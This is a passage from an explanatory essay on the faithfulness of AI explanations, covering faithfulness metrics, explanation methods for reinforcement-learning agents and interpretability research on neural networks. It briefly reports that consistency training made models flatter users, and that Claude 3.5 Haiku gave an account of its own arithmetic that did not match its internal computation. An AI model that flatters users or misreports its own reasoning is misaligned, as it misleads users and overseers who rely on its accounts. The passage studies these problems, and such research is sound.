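Even deleting a whole rule may leave the behaviour unchanged. On its first move, the eight-puzzle agent slid tile 6 down because a rule rated that move "best". Without the rule, the three possible moves tie, so the agent looks one move ahead. Moving 6 down scores 1 and the other two moves score −1, so the agent makes the same move. By the removal formula, the rule has a comprehensiveness of zero, although it determined the move in the original run. Look-ahead search is the symbolic agent's backup, but unlike a neural network, this agent produces a trace that shows the tie and the search, so the engineer can see that it chose the move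 in a different way.

The order of lines in a trace can also mislead. Soar fires rules in parallel waves, and the order within a wave means nothing. An outside event can also make the reasoning just before an action irrelevant to that action. To show that one step depends on another, the engineer has to trace each fact back to the firing that created it, or change the earlier fact and see whether the later step changes.

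If an engineer blocks a correct chunk, the substate reasoning gives the same result by a different process. This conflicts with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many evaluations, though they don't necessarily endorse it: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explained the chunk and the substate reasoning differently would be unfaithful, even though hiding the difference is what would make an explanation unfaithful.

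### When the tests disagree

Whether an explanation is judged faithful often depends on the test used. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models gave for their answers to common-sense questions. On average, the metrics disagreed in 48 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

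Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this can happen without any error of measurement. They construct a model with four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign a weight to every feature, and the removal tests use the two features with the highest weights. A third metric, infidelity, compares the weights with the effects of changing the input:

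infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

| Weights in the explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric prefers a different explanation. The features interact, so the effect of removing two together isn't the sum of removing each alone.

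Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "be faithful" is an incomplete instruction, because the same explanation can be read as different claims. "The robot waited because of the red light" could mean that it would not have waited without the red light, or that the light alone was enough to make it wait. They would choose the test based on how the explanation will be used. This seems right, but it gives a developer some room to pick a test that makes the explanation look good, so the claim and the test should be chosen before anyone sees the scores.

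### The bias from scoring only correct answers

Some studies test explanations only where the model's answer was right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how this changes the result. They gave language models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer. A symbolic program recomputed that answer after each change. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer was right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it responded correctly to the change. The average of A over all problems is E[A], and over the correctly answered ones it is E[AC]/E[C]. The difference is

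gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where Cov(A, C) measures how far the two kinds of success go together. If they tend to occur on the same problems, leaving out the wrong answers raises the score.

GLM-5.3 solved about half of 1,000 problems. The score was 50.7 per cent on all the problems and 58.1 per cent on those it had solved. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. The score was higher on solved problems for all four models, but only the two largest gaps were statistically significant on their own. The models solved problems with fewer operations more often, and they also coped better with changes on those problems. The number of operations accounts for about 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is still unexplained.

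Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer wherever possible. A more basic reason to do so, from Jacovi and Goldberg, is that people need explanations of wrong answers as much as of right ones. But the score partly reflects skill at arithmetic, because a model that follows its stated steps but makes a mistake after the change counts as a failure. The measure is also hard to use outside such artificial tasks, because there is rarely a program that can supply the right answer after each change.

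### Training a model to agree with its own explanations

If an explanation implies predictions about behaviour, a developer could train the model until the two agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this as part of a broader programme of training for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, whereas they would score sets of related answers with a consistency function φ and maximise its average:

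E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Here the *x*s are inputs, the *y*s are the model's outputs, and φ might be 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. One of the outputs can be the model's description of itself. For example, the developer could ask the model which layer retrieves the location of Paris, patch that layer, and score whether the effect matches the model's answer. For written reasoning, the developer would change the factor described as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

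Pres and colleagues recognise that a model could satisfy such a function in useless ways, such as being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would therefore combine it with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also cite a study in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Training can change the description to match the behaviour or the behaviour to match the description, and Pres and colleagues want to use both methods. Changing the behaviour may make the explanation true of the retrained model, but the explanation remains false of the model that acted earlier.

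A test also becomes weaker evidence once a model has trained on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three language models on one faithfulness metric at a time and then scored them on the others. Among four metrics that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and in 51 of 72 on a second. If the metrics all measured the same thing, the gains should have carried over far more reliably. A developer who trains on one test therefore needs to evaluate the model with different ones.

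## What do explanation methods for neural agents show?

A neural agent keeps no decision trace, so anyone who wants its reasons has to work them out from something else, such as its value estimates, recordings of its behaviour or the data it learned from. Researchers call this field explainable reinforcement learning. Its methods answer different "why" questions, and a small puzzle makes the differences easier to see:

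```
.  .  .  .
K  ~  A  D
```

The agent (A) stands next to a locked door (D). The key (K) is two cells to the left, behind a puddle (~). The agent can try to move in four directions, and it stays put if it runs into the edge or the locked door. It picks up the key by entering its cell. Opening the door earns 10 points and ends the game. The agent loses 1 point for every attempted move and 1 more for every step into the puddle.

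### How rewards become a policy

The agent starts without knowing that keys open doors. At first it tries actions more or less at random, and it gradually improves its estimates of how many points each one leads to. In Q-learning, a common method that Saulières describes, these estimates are called Q-values. The agent updates them after each move almost as Soar updates its numerical preferences, except that Q-learning uses the value of the best next action rather than the one the agent takes. If later points count in full, the value of "left" settles at 3 with enough practice, which is 10 points for the door minus the points lost for five moves and two puddle crossings. The other three first moves are each worth 2.

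In larger problems, a neural network computes these values. Other algorithms train the network to output a probability for each action, often with an estimate of how good the current state is. Either way, the natural record of a step is the agent's observation, action and reward, plus numbers such as "left 3, up 2, right 2, down 2". These numbers show how close the alternatives were, which a video of the agent could not, but like the utilities in ACT-R, they don't include the reasons for preferring one action to another.

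### One move explained in three ways

The agent moves left into the puddle, although it could walk round along the top row. Why?

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a choice was sensitive to. It needs one observation and access to the network's outputs. A common version blurs one small patch at a time and measures the effect:

saliency of patch *i* = |Q(x, a) − Q(x with patch *i* blurred, a)|

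The result is a heat map. Suppose that blurring the key lowers the value of "left" from 3 to 1.2, blurring the puddle raises it to 3.6, and blurring the door barely changes it. The map is then brightest over the key. Other versions calculate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, mask whole objects, or read the network's attention weights.

Reward decomposition shows which kinds of reward made one action better than another. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed it as a method of explanation in 2019. Before training, the designer splits the reward into named parts. The agent learns a separate value for each part and chooses the action with the highest total. To compare two actions, the method subtracts the values part by part:

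Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

If the agent goes up first, its best plan is to reach the key along the top row and cross the puddle once on the way back, which takes seven moves. Compared with "up", "left" therefore scores +2 for moves, −1 for the puddle and 0 for the door. When the score has many parts, the method can list only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which in this case is just the saved moves.

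A third option is to find out what would have happened otherwise. This requires a simulator. The researcher returns to the same situation, forces a different action, and then lets the agent follow its own policy. After "up", the agent finishes with 2 points instead of 3. (The term "counterfactual explanation" often refers to something else, the change in the input that would have led the agent to choose differently.)

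| Source | What it gives for the move left |
|---|---|
| Decision trace of a symbolic agent | Goal: open the door. It is locked and the agent has no key. New goal: fetch the key. Options: through the puddle or along the top. Choice: the puddle, because that route costs less |
| Saliency map | A bright patch over the key and a fainter one over the puddle |
| Reward decomposition | Moves +2, puddle −1, door 0 |
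| Counterfactual outcome | Left: five moves, 3 points. Up: seven moves, 2 points |

The reward decomposition leaves out the key because picking it up earns no points. The saliency map highlights the key but doesn't show what it is for, and an agent that had only learned to walk towards key-coloured objects might produce the same map. The counterfactual run shows that "up" would have been worse, but the agent didn't make that comparison when it moved, whereas a Soar agent that looked ahead to break a tie would have. Only the trace contains the step from "the door is locked" to "fetch the key first".

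### Untested stories about saliency maps

In the late 2010s, researchers often used saliency maps to explain how agents played video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims based on these maps from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

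Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself. Moving an object within the game, unlike blurring part of the screen, gives the agent an unusual but valid scene.

Atrey and colleagues' first example was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes clear a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a saliency map may light up around it, so people had concluded that the agent was aiming at the tunnel. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became fainter on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

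The other two stories came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the map as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, set it to random values or kept resetting it to zero. The agent earned less in every case, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed, so the map did not reflect a change that affected the agent's play. Enemies also seemed to become brighter as they came closer, but the researchers found almost no relationship between distance and brightness, either in measurements over 1,000 frames or when they moved the enemies.

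Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. Their experiments covered only two games and one training method. The Breakout test measured brightness, not where the agent sent the ball, so an agent that aims at tunnels only in their usual place could have produced the same result. These limits don't affect the survey, in which 43 of the 46 claims were based only on saliency maps.

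### What reward bars can get wrong

A reward decomposition consists of the numbers that the agent adds up to choose an action, so there is more reason to consider it faithful than an explanation based on a heat map. Its predictions about what will happen next can still be wrong.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older training method in a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The method learns each part of the reward as if the agent will pursue only that part from then on. One agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, but the agent's values implied that any other move would leave time to collect some gold as well. Those values correctly explained why the agent kept walking into the wall, but they wrongly predicted its behaviour, because it never went to get the gold.

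The remedy is to find the next action that is best overall and update every part for that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part then converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, although the values were nearly exact in their small grid.

They also used the method on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the ground, its decisions depended almost entirely on small bonuses and penalties that the designers had added to guide learning, such as a penalty for speed, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Someone watching the agent land well could not have seen this. But this kind of check requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts and an agent trained on those parts from the start.

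### Summaries made of important moments

Someone choosing between two agents needs to know how each one generally behaves, and full recordings are long and mostly dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments at which the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the experiments, the program processed 50 games, kept the five highest-scoring moments, and made a 40-step clip around each. In a second version, a higher-scoring new clip can replace only the most similar one already chosen, so that the five clips don't all show the same situation.

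In the key puzzle, the first move has an importance of 3 − 2 = 1. When the agent is back in the same cell with the key, opening the door is worth 9 and stepping back into the puddle is worth 6, so the importance is 3. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore choose the obvious last move over the odd-looking first one. It finds moments when a bad move would be much worse than the best one, which are not always the moments people want explained.

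Amir and Amir tested the summaries on 40 people, who saw clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose one to play for them. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied version of HIGHLIGHTS helped with the hardest pair. People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had chosen correctly.

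*HIGHLIGHTS* relies on the agent's own estimates of which states are important, so it may miss a weak agent's critical moments. It also summarises each agent separately. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the states rated as important.

Researchers have since added to these clips or replaced them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines important moments with bars for each type of reward, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets users search an agent's behaviour for themselves. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir have a language model write the summary from a log of 50 games. In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred this text to a HIGHLIGHTS video, but participants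 were not significantly better at recognising the agent from the text than from the video.

The language model received only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, along with its rewards, so any reason in its text was inferred from that record. One participant nevertheless wrote that the text explained why the agent turned at odd places. Experts accepted most of the points in the summaries, though they had also seen only videos. All of them rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls".

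*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern for teams of agents. A common display shows each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, which can mislead because the agents may act differently together. The study's 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with a new type of summary, but their ratings showed little preference for it. People's preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to which explanation will teach them more.

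### Scoring whole paths

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extend the HIGHLIGHTS formula from single moments to a whole path, or trajectory. They multiply the importance of each state by a term R(s, a), and take the average over the path:

I_path = average of I(s) × R(s, a)

The version of R that worked best compares the value of the current state with that of the final state, as a measure of progress towards the goal. The researchers used it to rank paths that a spacecraft-landing agent had produced during training. The top five paths had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. When the researchers used the original importance formula instead, the top five had an average reward of 117 and ran until the 1,000-step limit.

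To explain why the agent took one path and not another, the method then forces a different action at each point on the chosen path in turn and lets the agent continue from there. These changes always lowered the reward on the path chosen by the new formula, but sometimes raised it on the path chosen by the old one.

This is good evidence that the chosen path was better than those alternatives. But the method selects the path with the best outcome from the top-ranked ones, which makes a favourable comparison more likely. It also shows only that the path was good, not that the agent worked this out in advance. People usually want to understand a fully trained agent, but Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers less insight into such an agent, whose paths are nearly all of similar quality.

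### Retraining without some of the experience

Another possible explanation for a policy's behaviour is the experience it learned from. A survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describes methods for finding the individual training steps whose removal would most change an agent's value estimates. Later researchers removed whole groups of trajectories, trained new policies without them, and attributed any change in behaviour to the missing data.

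Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt this idea to agents that have to balance several goals. One of their examples is a simulated running robot that should be fast but also save energy. The method works as follows:

1. The trained agent, called the expert, produces 25 runs for a given balance between the two goals.
2. A program cuts the runs into segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments together.
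3. The researchers train one copy of the agent on all the segments, and further copies that each lack one group.
4. They compare how well the copies do on each goal.

With equal weight on both goals, the full copy scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. A copy without one group of segments scored 2,387 and 1,813. Videos showed that the segments in this group were short, slow hops, so it makes sense that the copy without them ran faster and used more energy.

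To measure such shifts, Rajapakse and colleagues calculate the relative loss on each goal, ΔR₁ and ΔR₂, and combine them using the weights of the goals:

score = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

Losses on both goals largely cancel out, so a high score suggests that the group affects the balance between the goals and not just overall performance. For the short hops, the formula gives |0.5 × (−0.340) − 0.5 × 0.148| = 0.244. The paper's table for this robot shows 0.488 because it leaves out the weights.

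Rajapakse and colleagues recognise that the copies are a weak point. Even the full copy was slower than the expert, which scored 1,975 for speed. The segments also come from the finished expert rather than from the data that trained it, so the experiment shows which behaviour a copy needs in its training data, but only indirectly what shaped the expert. When speed had three times the weight of energy, removing any one group made little difference. The remaining groups may have been enough to teach the same behaviour, which would hide the importance of the removed group.

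### A causal model of actions and goals

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explain an action by tracing how it contributes to a goal. They tested the method on a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings and armies and try to destroy each other.

The method starts with a diagram of causes that a person has to supply. In this diagram, supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. Each arrow corresponds to an action. While the agent trains, the system records its experience and fits an equation to each relationship. It answers "why?" by following the arrows from the action to the goal, leaving out intermediate links if the chain is long. It answers "why not?" by calculating the conditions that would favour the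 alternative action and reporting how they differ from the actual ones.

For example, a user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The system compares the agent's one depot with the best number according to its equations, which is three. It then generates the explanation that more depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the fitted equations could predict the agent's next action. In StarCraft, the simplest type of equation predicted it correctly 94.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 56.9 per cent for a walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle properly.

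They then recruited 120 people and divided them equally between four conditions. Each person watched five 15-second clips and, except in the condition without explanations, could ask about the agent's actions. Participants then predicted what the agent would do next in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

| Type of explanation | Average score out of 16 |
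|---|---|
| Causal, standard version | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The standard causal version did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables only (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. The improvement of about 2.4 points equals slightly more than one extra correct prediction. People also found the standard version more complete and satisfying than the list of relevant variables, but there was no significant effect on their trust in the agent.

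But the causal diagram describes how StarCraft works, so it would help someone predict any sensible player. The study therefore doesn't show whether people learned about this agent or about the game. Repeating it with an agent that had a known odd habit would help distinguish the two, because a general understanding of StarCraft would then lead to wrong predictions.

### Does any of these methods recover the agent's steps?

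Saliency maps, reward decomposition, causal answers and counterfactual runs from a single state each explain one decision. HIGHLIGHTS and written summaries describe an agent's behaviour in general. Path scores cover a whole run, and retraining links patterns of behaviour to data.

Some of these explanations follow the order of events in the game. A path shows the agent fetching the key before it opens the door, and a causal chain leads from depots to an army to destroyed buildings. However, the network may compute each action in a single pass without representing any of those stages, and none of the methods would reveal whether it represents them.

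Reward decomposition comes closest to showing the network's computation, because it shows the last values the network calculates before the choice. A saliency map connects the network's input to its output, but neither method shows what happens in between. Researchers can also train a readable decision tree or program to imitate the network, but any steps it shows are those of the imitation rather than the network. Saulières finds this approach in 34 works.

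## Why are step sequences hard to extract from neural networks?

A Soar agent stores its chosen operator in a known place in memory, so printing it is easy. Training a neural network doesn't reserve a place for choices or give them names, so a researcher who wants the steps has to search for them.

### No labels for states, options or choices

For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer holds a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic each layer does, but not which of the numbers, if any, stand for a fact such as "the door is locked".

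An explanation of such a network needs two parts, according to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*: the algorithm that the network follows, and the place in the network where each part of it happens. The second part includes a mapping, τ, from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. For example, τ might count activity above 0.6 in a certain unit as "locked" and anything lower as "unlocked". The mapping is consistent if translating before a step gives the same result as translating after it:

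τ(network's next activity) = algorithm's next step from τ(current activity)

In Soar, the mapping comes with the program, but researchers have to find one for a trained network, and there are many possibilities to check. Even the tiny Tower of Hanoi network described earlier, with its 16 intermediate units, has 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 different groups of units that might together represent a fact such as "the medium disc must go to B first".

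Researchers narrow the search in two ways. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then try to interpret it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like the algorithm's variables. The second approach can find only algorithms that somebody has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose which ones to try.

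### Units and concepts don't match one to one

Many units in a neural network respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes the steps harder to find. One proposed cause is superposition, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes as a model representing more concepts than it has neurons, so that it can't give each concept its own neuron.

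Suppose a delivery robot's network has only two units for three rare sights. It could give each sight its own pattern of activity:

| Sight | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 1 | 0 |
| Fallen tree | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Loose dog | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a sight, a later layer multiplies the current activity by that sight's row, adds the two products and ignores any total below zero. If only the tree is in view, its total is 1 and the other two totals are −0.5, so the network detects only the tree. If the tree and the dog are both in view, the activity is (−1, 0) and each has a total of only 0.5. If all three sights are in view, the activity cancels to zero and the network detects nothing. The scheme works only because the robot hardly ever sees two of them at once.

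Someone who watched only unit 1 couldn't tell a tree from a dog, because unit 1 helps represent all three sights and the tree is represented across both units.

The usual remedy is to train a second network that imitates the first but has far more units, with only a few active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Their replacement has 30 million units, called features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". For a given prompt, the researchers trace how the active features influence one another and draw the result as an attribution graph.

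The imitation is imperfect, so each graph also contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. When the model had to name the opposite of "small", one important step seemed to work by changing what the model attended to, which the graph could not show. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

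In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that networks are tangled in this way. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for it. In his view, most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from there. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

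From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activity are treated separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity one counts. A second Goodfire study suggests that weak activity often matters little. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

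If Cammarata is right, this obstacle is much smaller than most researchers have believed. But even a network with perfectly labelled units would be like a Soar agent's working memory without the log of rule firings. An observer could see which facts were present but would still have to work out which of them led to the action.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

A list of steps assumes that one thing happens after another. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which that assumption fails, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. A symbolic agent that adds column by column, as children learn to do at school, gets the same answer quite differently:

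| | Column-by-column agent | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | Path 1: something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92. Path 2: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Later work | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9 | Combine the two: near 92 and ending in 5 |
| Answer | 95 | 95 |

The symbolic agent can't finish the tens column until it has checked for a carry, so its steps have a real order. In Haiku, neither path needs the other's result. A numbered list would add an order that the computation doesn't have. A diagram with two branches would be more accurate.

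When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer 95 within this conversation and found the same features as before, and neither path contains a carry. The reply would be a faithful explanation of what the symbolic agent does, but it is only a plausible explanation of what Haiku does. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

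The difference matters for diagnosing errors. If the size estimate had been 89 instead of 92, and the model had chosen the nearest number ending in 5, it would have answered 85, the same answer a column-by-column agent would give if it failed to carry. A teacher who saw only the answer, or believed the model's own account, would try to correct the carrying, even though the error was in the size estimate.

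Some experimental evidence supports the labels given to the last-digit features. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

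Parallel paths can also make it hard to say which steps a network took. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a two-step process, but the graph also contains a shortcut alongside it, so there is no clear yes or no answer to whether the model worked out the state first.

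Separate paths can also mislead an experimenter. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment in which a model seemed to use the fact that a text was in Spanish both for routine language processing and, separately, for reporting and reasoning about the language. An intervention disrupted only the reporting and reasoning. An experimenter who just asked the model about the language might have concluded that the model had lost the fact, although it was still using it for routine processing.

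### Layers and passes are not decisions

A network's layers run in a fixed order, but they don't correspond one-to-one with steps of reasoning. The designer sets the number of layers before training, and it doesn't change with the problem. A 40-layer network normally uses all 40 layers whether it is adding 2 and 2 or answering a question that would take a person ten steps. One layer can contain parts of several computations, as with Haiku's two addition paths, and a single inference can be spread over several layers.

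Recurrent networks run the same layers repeatedly, which looks more like Soar's decision cycle. A Soar cycle counts as a decision because it ends with a fixed procedure that selects an operator or reports an impasse. But a pass through a recurrent network might examine one option, examine several at once, or only refine an earlier estimate. Researchers can find out which only by experiment, and they have tested some networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and others that play chess.

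The order of a language model's output isn't a reliable guide to the order of its computation either. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku sometimes has features for candidate rhymes active at the end of one line of verse, before it starts writing the next. In one couplet, changing those features affected the final rhyme only if the researchers did it at the line break, so the model had apparently chosen the second line's last word before it began writing that line.

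### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Even if a sequence of steps passes every test, a different sequence may pass them too. Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. Here are two, where A and B are the inputs:

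- Method 1: work out "A or B" and "A and B". Answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- Method 2: work out "A but not B" and "B but not A". Answer 1 if either is true.

The two methods always give the same answer but take different steps. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate results are true in method 1 and false in method 2. An explanation of why the network answered 0 would therefore depend on which method it used.

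Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations, with a consistent mapping at every stage. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A circuit can do the job without being what the network normally uses, so the second search used a stricter test. The researchers changed internal values and checked whether the network and the proposed algorithm responded in the same way. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

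The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the two middle layers from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings in the stricter test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

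These totals exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to know the steps. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, although both would give a person the same list of steps. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which rule out few explanations. When the researchers trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A large language model performs a vast number of tasks with the same weights, which may rule out many false explanations, but it also has far more units in which false explanations can be found. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

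Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the candidates may differ by a single unit or connection. Méloux and colleagues think it might help to require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider the more relaxed view that any explanation is acceptable if it lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour, but not for someone who asks which reasons the network acted on, since methods 1 and 2 predict the same answers but give different reasons.

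### What makes Soar's level special?

These standards may seem to be applied less strictly to Soar's trace. Soar also fires rules in parallel, and its trace leaves out the matcher, the part of the program that compares rules with memory, and everything the processor does to run it. Every trace is written at some level of description. If a Soar trace can leave out the matcher, it seems unfair to object when an account of a network leaves out most of the arithmetic.

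Soar's level of description is enough to determine what happens next, which justifies it better than being easy to read does. Readability would make the trace plausible without making it faithful. An engineer can work out the next operator from the facts in memory, the rules, their learned numbers, any new input and any random picks, without knowing how the matcher works. If someone replaced the matcher with a slower one that found the same matches, the agent would go through the same reasoning, although delays might change how it interacts with the outside world. Changes at this level also have the effects that the rules imply. For example, prohibiting an operator stops the agent from selecting it.

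Soar also has a bottleneck, because the preferences from all the rules that fire in parallel go to one decision procedure, which selects at most one operator at a time. These selections form a sequence, so the trace doesn't need to put the parallel firings in order.

A neural network would have a level of description as good as a symbolic agent's if researchers could read a manageable set of variables from its activity, predict its later variables and actions from these alone, and change them with the expected results. This would have to work in new situations as well as those used to find the variables. Tracr, the compiler mentioned earlier, produces networks whose weights carry out a known program, so being a neural network does not rule out having such a level.

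The evidence is incomplete for networks that learned their weights from data. The Texas experiment suggests that "which state?" is a variable in Haiku's answer to one question, but the shortcut and the error nodes show that this variable doesn't fully account for the answer. Training rewards good outputs and doesn't require a network to select one option at one point. Some networks may develop something like a bottleneck anyway, but others may not have a single sequence of steps to find.

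Step sequences are easier to extract from Soar partly because its developers wrote the program that connects the computer's electrical signals to the operators, so they already know how the two correspond. Someone who had only the signals would have to search for the steps much as someone studying a trained network does, and might also find several explanations that fit.

### Translating internal activity into text

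Large networks have proved so hard to explain completely that two prominent research teams have changed direction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write.

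A less ambitious approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. An early version, *LatentQA*, trained a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the first model's activity. This required examples of activity paired with descriptions, but nobody knows the right descriptions, so the researchers had to generate approximate ones.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such examples by training two copies of the model together. The first turns a list of internal values, *h*, into a description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the values:

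h → description → h′

Training rewards the pair for making *h*′ close to *h*. Anthropic explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

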